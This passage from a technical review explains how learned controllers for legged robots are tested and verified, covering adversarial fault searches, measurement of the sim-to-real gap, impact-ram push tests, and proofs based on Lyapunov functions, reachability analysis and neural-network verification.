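One reproducible fall refutes the claim that a policy never falls in a given simulator within given limits, however unlikely the disturbance was. The simulated fall does not establish that the real robot has the same fault, but testers can settle that by pairing the simulator with hardware.

A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because it may have missed real failures. The adversary with the reversed reward found no falls in a controller that another adversary could topple. Lin and colleagues report an even clearer case, from a task in which a car has to climb out of a valley. Random testing found 56 failures in 100,000 tests of the trained driver. A search based on a generative model, which concentrates its tests in small parts of the range, found no failure in 19 of 20 runs of up to 100,000 tests each.

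A random test that produces no failures bounds the failure rate for the kinds of cases it sampled. A search that finds no failures gives no such bound, because the algorithm chose its cases and may have missed the dangerous ones. The retrained ANYmal policy's resistance at 5 degrees therefore shows only that retraining removed the weaknesses this kind of adversary could find. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness. They also did not attack the policy's 208 terrain-height readings, although they expect those to be vulnerable too.

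A tester can check whether a search can find faults by planting one. The policy trained without sideways pushes had a known gap, and the adversary found it. The tester could train a version of the controller under test with a gap in its training that matters at the site, then run the same search on it. If the search misses the planted fault, finding nothing in the real controller is very little evidence that it is robust. If the search finds the fault with several random seeds, a clean result on the real controller deserves more confidence, at least for faults of that kind.

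## Carrying simulation results over to the real robot

A thousand simulated runs without a fall are evidence only about the simulated robot. To apply that evidence to the real one, a tester has to measure how far the two can differ and check that the simulated safety margin is larger than that difference. A single matching result is not enough. Shi and colleagues' simulator correctly predicted that their attack would topple the real ANYmal with orientation errors of 3 degrees but not 2, but those two outcomes are little evidence that the simulator is accurate for other floors, speeds or disturbances.

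### Measuring the gap one step at a time

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) define the sim-to-real gap as a measurable number. Their real robot is a quadruped with a pre-built walking controller, while their model has only two position coordinates and a heading. To compare the two, they project the real state onto the model, keeping only the quantities that the model also has.

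One measurement takes three steps:

1. Record the robot's state and project it, which gives a position and a heading.
2. Give the robot and the model the same command.
3. After 0.1 seconds, project the robot's new state and compute its distance from the model's prediction.

Suppose the command is to walk straight ahead at 0.1 m/s. The model predicts 1 cm of forward movement, but the robot moves 0.7 cm forward and drifts 0.4 cm to the left. Ignoring heading, the error is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 cm. The model starts each measurement from the robot's actual state, so errors do not accumulate across measurements.

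The tester repeats this N times with random starting points and commands, and takes the largest error, Λ, as the estimate of the gap. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new error drawn the same way exceeds Λ with probability at most ε. This is the same formula as for runs without a failure, with an error larger than Λ now counting as a failure.

Akella and colleagues took 100 measurements on the quadruped in a 5 m by 5 m area, at commanded speeds of up to 0.15 m/s. Since 0.97^100 is just under 0.05, their Λ covers at least 97 per cent of such errors with 95 per cent confidence. They also checked the formula on the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech. The gap they calculated from 600 measurements there should have covered 99.5 per cent of errors, and it did when they checked it against 2,400 measurements.

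They then added a random error of up to Λ to every step of the model and used it to test software that steers the robot around obstacles. They tried at least ten sets of steering controllers before finding one that met its goal in at least 99 per cent of simulated layouts, with 95 per cent confidence. The real quadruped then completed ten random layouts without further tuning.

Ten successes alone are weak evidence, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Most of the support has to come from the measured gap, which covers a single step. A simulated run could last 200 steps. If 3 per cent of steps exceed Λ, a 200-step run contains six such steps on average. To show that at most 5 per cent of these runs contain any, a tester would need ε = 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025, which requires about 12,000 measurements. An occasional larger error may do no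 harm, because the steering software corrects the robot's position as it goes.

Persistent errors are more worrying because the added errors are random and tend to cancel out, whereas a real robot may drift left on every step. A cautious tester could let an adversary choose the errors within Λ instead of drawing them at random.

A model that includes only the robot's position and heading can support a claim about hitting obstacles, but not one about falling. A claim about falling requires a model that includes at least the trunk's height, tilt and velocity. The measurements must also cover the moments when the feet land, because simulators are least accurate at those moments.

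### Subtracting the gap from a safety margin

A tester can also measure the gap between simulation and the real robot directly in a property's robustness score. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) does this for a Unitree A1 with a model-based trotting controller. The property requires that, after a new speed command, the robot overshoots by no more than a set amount in the first half second and stays within a set tolerance of the command for the next second. The score is the smallest margin to these limits over that time, in metres per second.

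Two searches cover commands from 0.2 m/s backwards to 0.3 m/s forwards. One runs only in simulation and looks for the command with the lowest average score. The other runs the robot and the simulator on the same commands and looks for the largest average difference between their scores. The real score at any command cannot be lower than the simulated score minus the difference, so

worst real score ≥ worst simulated score − largest gap

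In the laboratory, the simulated worst case was 0.014 and the gap was 0.105, which gives

0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091 m/s

A negative result means that the simulation cannot rule out the robot breaking the limit, not that it will. In this case the robot did break it, scoring −0.0454 in its worst laboratory run, at full forward speed. Akella and colleagues think this probably happened because a draining battery left the motors too weak to hold the top speed.

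The gap was larger outdoors than in the laboratory. It peaked at 0.127 on a stone ramp of about 4 degrees, where the robot walked backwards and the guaranteed score fell to −0.113. The gaps on grass and sand were nearly equal. All the outdoor failures involved slipping.

These differences could determine where a developer may claim that the robot is safe. If a better controller had a simulated worst score of 0.12 and the same gaps, its guaranteed score would be 0.015 in the laboratory and −0.007 on the ramp. The operational design domain could then include the laboratory floor but not the ramp.

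To save hardware runs, both searches use Bayesian optimisation. After each run, the algorithm fits a curve that estimates the result at every speed, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. It then tests the speed where the estimate plus a multiple of its uncertainty is highest, and it stops when the uncertainty there falls below a chosen tolerance, which was 0.003 m/s for the gap. Because the results determine when the search stops, a tester cannot fix the number of hardware runs in advance. In 120 repetitions of the simulated search, the estimates of the worst score differed by at most 0.009.

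The guarantee depends on the tester's assumption about how sharply the result can change with the command. Such an assumption is reasonable for speed tracking but much less so for falls, because in the tests on Digit, nearly identical impacts had opposite outcomes. A search that assumes a smooth curve can miss a narrow band of dangerous cases. The bound also applies to the average score at the worst speed, so a single run can do worse.

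For a learned policy, the choice between the two kinds of gap depends on how often the developer retrains it. Applying a gap in the score takes only one subtraction, but the gap covers one property of one controller, so each new policy needs new measurements. Applying a gap in the state takes more simulation, but testers can use the same gap to check several properties. The state gap also needs new measurements if the retrained policy visits different states.

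### When the simulator cannot start where the robot did

Both methods assume that the simulator can start from the robot's state, which is often impossible for a full model of a legged robot. Spot, for instance, cannot measure its body height directly with its onboard sensors, so the simulator cannot reproduce its exact foot contacts. If the robot and the simulation start in even slightly different states, their paths soon diverge, and comparing them moment by moment exaggerates the gap between simulation and reality.

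*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* compares the distributions of data from simulation and the real robot. The researchers ran a learned policy on the robot through four command sequences, five times each, and repeated the same commands in simulation. They then measured how much the distributions of joint positions, joint speeds and policy outputs differed. One of their measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average movement that turns one distribution into the other. If a knee is at 40, 50 and 60 degrees in simulation and at 43, 53 and 63 on the robot, the distance is 3 degrees, regardless of the order of the readings.

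The researchers adjusted eight friction and motor parameters to reduce this distance, then retrained the policy. The real robot's top speed rose from 3.8 to 5.2 m/s. Some mismatch remained in the knees as the legs swung, because the simulator did not model the limit on the power the robot can distribute to its motors. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) used a similar measure on a Unitree Go2 quadruped. Under a policy trained for walking on its hind legs, the real robot drifted well forward when commanded to walk sideways.

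Twenty runs on the real robot are a practical way to find out what the simulator gets wrong. But a small distance between the simulated and real distributions of sensor readings does not bound the probability of a fall, because the few readings before a rare stumble hardly change the distribution.

### Hitting the robot the same way twice

For decades researchers have tested balance by shoving robots with hands, feet and hockey sticks. These tests are hard to compare with a simulation because nobody knows exactly how hard a push the robot withstood. Weng and colleagues therefore used a linear impactor, the pneumatic ram from their tests on Digit. Injury researchers also use this machine on crash-test dummies and hockey helmets.

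Compressed air drives a 6.4 kg ram in a straight line into the front of the robot's torso, 99 cm above the floor. Foam protects the robot's cameras. By setting the air pressure, the operator can control the ram's speed to within 0.1 m/s over a range of 1.5 to 4.4 m/s. Weng and colleagues began testing each controller at about 50 pounds per square inch and raised the pressure to at most 95, stopping early if the robot fell twice in a row. The handwritten controller took 13 impacts, the partly learned one 9 and the manufacturer's 14.

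The handwritten controller did best, withstanding an impact with a momentum of 26.4 kg·m/s, about the same as an Olympic boxer's average straight punch. This ranking is provisional because the tests included so few impacts and did not control the robot's foot positions.

Weng and colleagues describe each impact by its momentum instead of its force, because the force depends partly on the robot. A 6.4 kg ram at 4 m/s carries 25.6 kg·m/s. A robot that stops it in 0.02 seconds experiences an average force of 1,280 newtons. A robot that yields and takes 0.04 seconds to absorb the same impact experiences an average of 640 newtons. A test that fixes the force would therefore transfer different amounts of momentum to the two robots. Simulated push tests often fix the force, its duration and its direction, even as the trunk turns. To reproduce a hardware test, the simulator should include the moving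 ram and its padding.

Hand pushes vary in strength, direction and point of contact, and the person may push for longer when the robot yields. A tether that tightens early can hold up a robot that would otherwise fall. Digit hung loosely from an overhead rail that kept it from reaching the floor, so the testers had to judge from observation and recorded motion whether it would have fallen. Testers should leave enough slack in the tether, record when it tightens, and decide in advance what tilt or height counts as a fall.

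The same impact can produce different results depending on when in the robot's stride it lands. Weng and colleagues consider it unfair to force impacts to land at a particular point in the stride, since the stride is part of how each controller works. A tester can still record when in the stride each impact lands and reproduce that timing in simulation, which makes the comparison of robot and simulator more exact.

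Simpler rigs also work for smaller or stationary robots. *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (2024) pulls a standing humanoid with a weight on a rope. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) swings a 500-gram steel ball into a standing Go2, following a draft test method from the standards body ASTM. Even this test needs repeated trials, because the Go2's body pose and the point where the ball struck varied although its feet started in the same places each time.

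### Correcting the simulator where it is wrong

Using a single gap between simulator and robot for the whole domain can be too pessimistic, because a simulator may be accurate for most movements and poor for a few. In *Data-Driven Safety Verification for Legged Robots*, Ahn, Bang and colleagues (2022) instead learn a safety estimate that changes as data from the robot arrive.

One study simulated 2,048 episodes in which a Laikago quadruped tried to keep its balance, and cut them into short segments. An algorithm placed the segments on a two-dimensional map, with similar movements and outcomes close together, and divided the map into a 14-by-14 grid. Each cell has scores for "safe", "unsafe" and "uncertain" that add up to 1. The method initially reserves 0.3 of each cell's total for doubt about the simulator, so no cell can start with a safe score above 0.7.

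After every 40 sets of data from the robot, the method compares what happened with what the simulator predicted. Where they disagree, it increases the uncertainty and gives the simulated data less weight. The estimated safety of one cell fell from 70 to 50 per cent after the first update. The robot takes a recovery step whenever the estimate falls below 60 per cent, so this update would trigger one.

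Ahn and colleagues tested this method under easier conditions than a real deployment. They created the gap artificially by making the links in one simulation 20 per cent lighter and removing joint friction and sensor noise. The experiment shows that the estimate can respond to that kind of mismatch, but not that it can cope with wet floors or worn gears. In a separate reaching task with the humanoid Atlas, the method recognised 98.7 per cent of unsafe targets, so it would have approved about one in 77. The method also cannot correct cells that the robot never visits, which may include the most dangerous movements.

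### Letting a cheap simulator choose the expensive trials

In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a simulator to choose which hardware trials to run. They tried the method on a Unitree Go2 that had to follow commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. A trial failed if the average tracking error exceeded 0.7.

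The search began with ten random hardware trials, from which a small network learned to predict the real error. For each candidate command, the method then corrected the network's predictions using simulated results for similar commands:

estimate = average of (predicted real error − β × simulated error) + β × average simulated error

The second average uses additional simulated runs. The weight β depends on how strongly the predicted and simulated errors are correlated. If they are uncorrelated, β is zero and the simulated runs do not affect the estimate. With many simulated runs, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the estimate's variance by 25 per cent, and one of 0.9 reduces it by 81 per cent. The idea comes from *Sim2Val* (2025), which uses it to estimate average performance.

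The method favours commands unlike those already tested, keeps the ones with a high predicted error, and picks five that are well spread out. After the robot runs them, the network learns from the results and the method picks five more. The whole search used 2,000 simulated trials and 30 hardware trials, 20 of them chosen this way.

About 60 per cent of the new method's trials failed at an error threshold of 0.7, compared with 50 per cent for BAMS, an earlier method that also combines cheap and expensive tests. Errors of at least 1.0 occurred in 20 per cent of the new method's trials and in none of BAMS's. These figures are averages of two repetitions, and the difference at 0.7 is no larger than the variation between them. The severe failures that the new method found and BAMS missed are more convincing evidence.

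The experiment supports the conclusion that even a poorly matched simulator can help direct hardware trials, but it doesn't show that the method finds falls. The failures occurred because fast commands took the robot to a boundary of cardboard boxes, where its obstacle avoidance sensibly stopped it. A larger arena might have removed these failures. The simulator also ran a learned policy while the real robot ran Unitree's "sports mode", so the comparison combined a difference between controllers with the sim-to-real gap.

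### Spending a small number of hardware trials

A tester with a few dozen trials has to decide their purpose, because each purpose requires choosing the trials differently.

| Purpose | How to choose the trials | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Bound the model's error | Random states and commands | A gap for one step, with a stated probability |
| Estimate the failure rate | Random cases, each repeated in simulation | A range for the real failure rate |
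| Find faults | Cases that a corrected simulator predicts will fail | Examples of failure, but no rate |
| Compare resistance to impacts | Set momentum, with repeats at each level | A comparison for that kind of impact |

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) estimate the real failure rate by combining many simulated runs with a few paired real and simulated runs. Suppose a policy fails in 4 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs, and in 50 paired cases it fails five times on the robot and twice in simulation. The correction is (5 − 2) / 50 = 6 percentage points, so the estimated real failure rate is 10 per cent. Their method also gives a confidence interval that is valid for small samples.

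The saving in hardware trials is modest. Badithela and colleagues tested robot arms rather than legged robots, with 60 paired trials in each analysis. When the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 or 0.59, they needed 20 to 25 per cent fewer hardware trials for an equally narrow interval. When the correlation was about zero, simulations did not help, however many they ran. The correlation may well be low for falls, because small differences in foot placement can decide whether a robot falls.

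It therefore makes sense to start with about ten random paired trials. If the simulator predicts their results reasonably well, it can help with the rest of the testing. If not, the tester should fix the simulator or rely on hardware alone. In that case, 59 random runs without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. A tester who cannot do 59 runs should narrow the domain, for example to one floor and a lower top speed. This will not tighten the bound, but the trials will cover the smaller domain more thoroughly.

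Searches for faults should come before the random trials, since retraining the policy to repair a fault restarts the count.

### When an old bound no longer applies

A measured gap applies to the robot's condition on the day of the test. The weak battery in Akella and colleagues' laboratory run shows how quickly that condition can change. If they had measured the gap only with a full battery, they might have missed the violation.

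Batteries also lose voltage when several motors work hard at once. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) models a small two-legged robot with 14 joints and estimates that this voltage loss reduces peak torque by up to 19 per cent. In *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026), a jump drew so much current that the robot's supply voltage collapsed. This stopped happening after the developers added the battery to the simulator and penalised voltage drops in the reward. Gentle walking would not have revealed the problem, so a tester should measure the gap between simulation and robot during the most demanding movements in the domain, with the battery nearly empty.

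Wear changes a robot gradually. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists friction, material fatigue and temperature among the effects that simulators often leave out, and warns that a robot's performance can drift as its parts change. A payload changes the load on every joint and, if it sits high or to one side, also moves the centre of mass.

Even adding shoes can change how a controller performs on the real robot. In *SHOES* (2026), a barefoot legged robot walked backwards at only half the commanded speed, and shoes slowed it visibly further until the developers adapted the policy. On a slotted surface, however, the barefoot robot got a foot stuck in an opening, while the robot with shoes and an adapted policy walked across. Measuring the gap between simulation and the real robot on a flat floor would not have predicted either result.

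After such a change, a short check can show that an old bound has failed. Suppose the tester originally found that at most 3 per cent of one-step errors exceed Λ. After a repair, the tester takes 20 new random measurements, and three of the errors exceed Λ. If the old bound still held, this would happen only about 2 per cent of the time, so the tester should measure the gap again before relying on any simulated margin. A check that finds no errors above Λ is less informative, because with only 20 measurements the true share could still be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Restoring the original claim takes another 100 measurements.

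## Proving stability and safety mathematically

Tests and searches examine one run at a time. A mathematical proof can cover every starting state in a set and every sequence of disturbances within a stated limit, so it can rule out failures that random tests and adversarial searches might miss. But a proof applies to a set of equations, and researchers have so far completed such proofs only for equations much simpler than those of a whole legged robot.

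### Recording the gait once per step

In a steady gait, the robot returns to the same posture and speed after each step (or, for a quadruped, after each full round of the legs). Control theorists call this repeating motion a hybrid limit cycle because each foot landing interrupts the smooth motion with a sudden change.

To study it, they record the robot's state once per step, usually just after a foot lands. The return map F is the rule that turns one record into the next:

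next state = F(current state)

The steady gait is the state that F leaves unchanged. The gait is stable if a robot that starts slightly away from that state comes back to it.

Suppose a push makes a robot walk 0.10 m/s too fast, and each step multiplies the excess speed by 0.6. The excess falls to 0.06 m/s after one step and 0.036 m/s after two. After five steps, about 8 per cent of it remains (0.6⁵). If each step instead multiplied the excess by 1.1, it would grow by 61 per cent in five steps, and the gait would be unstable.

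A real robot can deviate in many ways at once, so a matrix A replaces the single factor. For small deviations,

next deviation ≈ A × current deviation

The eigenvalues of A are the factors by which it scales deviations in certain special directions. If they are all smaller than 1 in size, small deviations die out. They may still grow first. Suppose that a robot has a sideways drift a and a lean b, and that each step changes them to

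a′ = 0.6a + 2b

b′ = 0.5b

The eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.5, so the gait is stable. But a robot that starts with no drift and a lean of 1 has a drift of 2 after one step and 2.2 after two, before the drift begins to shrink. The robot could step off a narrow walkway even though its gait passes the stability test.

*Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots* (Madabushi, Harapanahalli and colleagues, 2026) estimates such a matrix by changing the starting state slightly, simulating one step and recording the difference. An assessor could do the same with a learned policy. A quadruped with twelve joints has 36 state variables: six for the position and orientation of the trunk, twelve joint angles, and the speeds of all eighteen. Changing each variable once takes about 36 short simulations, which is very little work.

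An eigenvalue test proves stability only for small deviations. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) notes that the test does not show how far the stability extends. An assessor needs that distance to know how hard a push the robot can withstand.

### How far the robot can stray and still recover

The region of attraction is the set of all states from which the robot returns to its gait. A push that takes the robot outside this region leads to a fall or to some other motion.

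It is rarely possible to calculate this region exactly, so engineers look for a smaller region that they can prove lies inside it. Their main tool is the Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It is a function V of the robot's state with three properties:

- V is zero at the steady gait.
- V is positive everywhere else.
- V decreases whenever the robot moves from a state other than the steady gait.

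Arena, Li Noce and Patanè (2024) compare V to a generalised energy in *Stability and Safety Learning Methods for Legged Robots*. A marble in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom, and we know this without calculating its path. Similarly, V lets us prove that the robot settles into its gait without solving the equations of motion.

Suppose that a deviation x changes at each step according to

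next x = 0.6x + 0.4x³

Near zero the cubic term is negligible and the factor is 0.6, as before. The function V = x² decreases when 0.6 + 0.4x² is less than 1, which is when x is between −1 and 1. A deviation of 0.9 becomes 0.83 and keeps shrinking, while a deviation of 1.1 becomes 1.19, then 1.39, and keeps growing. The eigenvalue test gives the factor of 0.6 but does not show the limit at 1.

When the state has several variables, the engineer looks for the largest value c such that V decreases at every state where V ≤ c, apart from the gait itself. If those states form a bounded set, a robot that starts in it cannot leave, because V would have to rise. The set is then a proven part of the region of attraction. If V is poorly chosen, the set may cover only a small part of a large region.

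Returning to the gait is a property of stability, and it does not cover everything that a safety property may demand. A robot can tilt by 40 degrees, recover, and still have broken a 30-degree limit. To prove that it never exceeds the limit, an assessor can use the reachable set, which contains every state the robot can get to from a given set of starting states. If the reachable set contains no state with a tilt of 30 degrees or more, the property holds for all those starts. (Barrier functions can also prove such limits, and engineers use them mostly in run-time protection.)

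### Working backwards from the gait

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a region of attraction by starting at the gait and working backwards in time. For years the method had no general way to handle the sudden changes of state that occur when a foot lands. Choi, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Computation of Regions of Attraction for Hybrid Limit Cycles Using Reachability*, added one. Their procedure has five steps:

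1. Choose a narrow tube of states around the gait, from which an existing controller can already bring the robot back.
2. Lay a grid over all the states of interest. Score each grid point by its distance from the gait minus the width of the tube, so that points inside the tube score below zero.
3. Step back in time by a short interval. At each point, find the motor command that leads to the lowest score, and give the point that score if it is lower than its own.
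4. Where a foot is striking the ground, copy the score of the state just after the impact.
5. Repeat until the steps cover the chosen length of time. From every point that now scores zero or less, the robot can reach the tube in that time.

The fourth step is the new one, and it adds almost nothing to the computing time.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on the rimless wheel, a hub with spokes that rolls down a slope without a motor. The wheel is a good test for new methods because it has only two state variables, an angle and its speed, and its exact region of attraction is known. On a grid of 201 by 201 points, the method recovered the whole region within a few minutes. An earlier method, which searches for polynomial Lyapunov functions, had found only part of it.

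They also tested it on the compass-gait walker, two straight legs joined by a motor at the hip. Its four state variables are two angles and their speeds. The grid had about 22 million points, and a computation covering 1.5 seconds, or just over two steps, took about 36 hours.

The larger region that Choi and colleagues found for this walker is for the best possible controller, because the third step of the procedure picks the best motor command at every point. When they analysed a particular handwritten controller instead, the verified region shrank to a small neighbourhood of the gait. An assessor needs a result for the specific controller on the robot, because showing that some controller could recover is no evidence that the robot's actual policy will.

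From some badly disturbed states, the best commands made the walker put its foot down first and use the force of the impact to return to its gait on the next step. The handwritten controller failed from the same states.

### Why the grid fails on a real robot

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 50 points per variable, the compass-gait walker would need 50⁴, or about 6 million. A quadruped with 36 state variables would need

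50³⁶ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁶¹

A computer that processed a trillion points a second would take more than 10⁴¹ years to go through them once. On level ground the robot's position and heading make no difference, so the assessor could drop three variables, but that still leaves about 10⁵⁶ points, too many even for much faster computers. A learned policy can also add variables. The simple ANYmal policy takes its own twelve previous target angles as input, so they become part of the state.

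One response is to replace the grid with a neural network that estimates the score of any state. In *Gait Switching and Enhanced Stabilization of Walking Robots with Deep Learning-based Reachability*, Xia, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained one for a two-link walker of the same kind. They sampled random states and penalised the network wherever its scores violated the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. They also penalised any difference between the scores just before and just after an impact. The network took step length as an extra input, so one training run of about 32 hours covered a family of gaits, whereas the grid method took 12 hours per gait.

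In tests from 6,600 starting states, a controller based on the network brought the walker back to its gait within two steps in 25.7 per cent of cases, 10 per cent more than two model-based controllers managed. Many of the starting states were probably impossible for any controller to recover from.

The network's estimated region contained 13.7 per cent of the starts, so nearly half of the recoveries, or more, began outside it. Xia and colleagues had calibrated the boundary to give a 95 per cent success rate in trials, so the region also contained states from which the walker did not recover. The region is therefore an estimate and not a proof, and they acknowledge that it "cannot precisely guarantee safety".

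An estimate can still improve the controller. When a strong push took the walker outside the region for its current step length, the software looked for another step length whose region contained the new state and switched to it. In the examples, the walker stayed up after switching but fell if it kept its original gait.

### Following one set of states through a step

Madabushi and colleagues avoid the grid by following a single set of states around the gait. The set is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with as many dimensions as the robot has state variables. Their check has four steps:

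1. Place an ellipsoid around the state just after a foot lands.
2. Compute a moving ellipsoid that is guaranteed to contain every path from the first one, and continue until it has passed completely through the moment of landing.
3. Find every state in which the moving ellipsoid meets the ground.
4. Apply the impact to all those states and check whether the results fit inside the original ellipsoid.

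If they fit, the robot is back inside the original ellipsoid after one step, and the same argument applies to every later step. The ellipsoids together form a tube that the robot never leaves, called an invariant set. If no state in the tube has the trunk below 0.35 m, this proves that the trunk never drops below that height, which no number of ten-second trials can prove.

The test system was a two-dimensional model of a two-legged walker with four state variables, all its mass at one point, and legs that can change length. The computation took 19.56 seconds, including 4.55 seconds to compile the program. Madabushi and colleagues report this alongside 36 hours for the grid method and 17.7 minutes for a polynomial method, both for the compass-gait walker, but warn that the figures are not directly comparable. The grid method also tackles the harder problem of finding the largest possible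 region.

The check is fast enough to repeat while designing a controller. Madabushi and colleagues started with a controller that adjusted only the push-off at each step, then added continuous feedback and used an optimiser to tune it to enlarge the tube, which became 4.25 times larger. They also simulated 15 landings from each of 100 starting points on the boundary of the first tube, and none of the runs left that tube.

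This is progress on computing time, but the proof is still far from covering a learned policy on a quadruped. The controller used linear feedback, which multiplies each deviation by a fixed number, and contained no neural network. The method needs coordinates in which the landing condition is a flat surface, and such coordinates may not exist for every robot. It proves that the robot stays in the tube, which is enough for many safety properties, but not that the robot converges to the original gait.

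### Bounding what a neural network can output

To extend such a proof to a learned policy, the assessor needs to know what the network can output for every state in a set. A network verifier is software that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs for every input in a range.

The simplest way to bound a network's output is to track the lowest and highest possible value of every neuron. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and two neurons. The first outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two together, so its true output is the absolute value of x, which lies between 0 and 1. Each neuron can reach 1, so the method gives an upper limit of 2. This limit is too high because the method does not account for both neurons depending on the same x, which prevents them from being large at the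 same time.

CROWN, a widely used verifier, keeps more of that connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines. Over this range, the first neuron is at most 0.5x + 0.5 and the second is at most −0.5x + 0.5. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives an upper limit of 1, which is exact. In larger networks the lines rarely fit so well, so the limits are wider than the true range.

*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) shows that a smaller range of inputs gives tighter limits. A verifier can therefore split the range into pieces and check each one. But halving the range of each of the simple ANYmal policy's 48 inputs produces 2⁴⁸ pieces (about 280 trillion), so the assessor has to choose which inputs to split.

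Verifiers can already check useful properties of a single control cycle. For example, an assessor could use one to calculate how far the knee target can move when the estimated direction of gravity is wrong by up to 3 degrees, the size of error that toppled the real ANYmal. A small movement for every normal posture would be reassuring, but it would not prove that the robot stays up, because a fall develops over many cycles.

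To cover many control cycles, the assessor has to alternate between two calculations. The verifier bounds the network's outputs, then the equations of motion turn those bounds into a range of next states, which becomes the input for the next cycle. Each pass adds some states that the real robot could never reach, and these carry over into the next pass. If every cycle widens the range by just 5 per cent more than it should, the range is about 11 times too wide after one second at 50 Hz and about 130 times too wide after two. Jafarpour and colleagues say it is well known that simply joining a verifier to a reachability tool can give overly conservative results. Their method tracks the network and the motion together, and they tested it on a simple vehicle and a linear model of a quadrotor drone.

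Foot contacts make the growth worse. A foot descending at 1 m/s lands 10 milliseconds later if it starts 1 cm higher, so at a given moment some states in the range have landed and others have not. The foot's vertical velocity is 0 if it has landed and −1 m/s if it has not. If the software encloses both states in one range, it also includes every velocity in between, which the robot hardly ever has. If it keeps them separate, it must track two sets, and four feet can produce up to 16 combinations of contact. Madabushi and colleagues list exponential growth of the set through such transitions among the main difficulties of applying reachability to walking.

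A loose bound never makes an unsafe controller look safe, but it can leave a controller's safety unproven. When the bound includes unsafe states, the assessor cannot tell whether the robot could really reach them or whether the calculation added them.

### What researchers have proved about learned policies

#### Certificates built from the value function

Training already produces something that resembles a Lyapunov function. The critic in PPO estimates the value function, which is the discounted reward still to come from each state. Written as a cost, this function is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and should fall as the robot approaches the goal. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) try to turn it into a stability certificate in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*.

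Discounting is the obstacle, because a policy that cares little about the future may let a deviation grow. Long and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has one state variable:

next x = 2x + u

where u is the controller's action and each step costs x² + u². Without control, the deviation doubles every step. Their formula for the best policy implies that with a discount factor of 0.99 each step multiplies the deviation by about 0.39. With a discount factor of 0.2, the best policy multiplies it by about 1.38, so the system is unstable although the policy is optimal for its cost. Stability requires a discount factor above 1/3.

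An existing method that adds a correction to the value function could prove stability only for factors above 0.81. It missed many stable cases because it required the certificate to fall at every single step. Long and colleagues require only that a weighted average over the next M steps is lower than the present value:

(1/M) × (σ₁V₁ + σ₂V₂ + … + σ_M V_M) < V₀

The weights σ cannot be negative and must average at least 1. Suppose V is 10 now, 12 after one step and 6 after two. An ordinary Lyapunov function cannot rise from 10 to 12. With weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the weighted average is (0.4 × 12 + 1.6 × 6) / 2 = 7.2, which is below 10, so the new condition holds. For the one-variable system, looking two steps ahead lowered the provable discount factor to 0.62, and looking further ahead brought it closer to 1/3.

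Long and colleagues worked with policies that were already trained. They added a small correction network to the value function and trained a second network to choose the weights. They tested the result on two standard tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. The condition held at all 10,000 test states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart and pole. These states are only a sample, so the tests do not prove that the condition holds everywhere. By the same calculation as for clean runs, 10,000 successes show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails at no more than 0.03 per cent of the pendulum's states. The tests also left out a small region around the goal, because learned policies often settle near the goal rather than exactly at it.

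Long and colleagues obtained formal proofs only when they trained the controller and the certificate together and kept the weights fixed. They then used a verifier derived from CROWN to check every state in the domain. The proofs cover a pendulum, a vehicle following a path, and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, which has six state variables. With a three-step lookahead instead of a one-step lookahead, the proven region more than doubled for the pendulum but grew by only 10 per cent for the quadrotor, and the checks took longer. The proofs assume that the equations of motion are known exactly. They state that they have not applied the method to humanoids.

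The relaxed condition lets V rise for a while, so the system can leave the proven region before it returns. The check guarantees only that the system stays within a larger domain, so an assessor who wants to prove a safety limit on tilt has to build that limit into the domain.

Near the goal, the Lyapunov function V and its rate of change are so small that numerical errors can give them the wrong sign. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos therefore add a quadratic term to the network and use it to prove that V strictly decreases there. Farther from the goal, an automatic solver searches for any state that breaks the Lyapunov conditions. If it finds none, the conditions are proved, because the solver rules out whole regions instead of sampling points.

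#### Training a policy that is easy to verify

Two policies can behave almost identically even though a verifier can bound one much more tightly than the other. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) use this fact during training in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*. At every iteration, they use CROWN to compute the reachable sets over the whole trajectory, then adjust the network according to the result. The training objective penalises sets that touch an obstacle, as well as the volume of the sets. Raising the weight on volume from 0.05 to 4 made the computed sets much tighter but barely changed how the vehicle drove.

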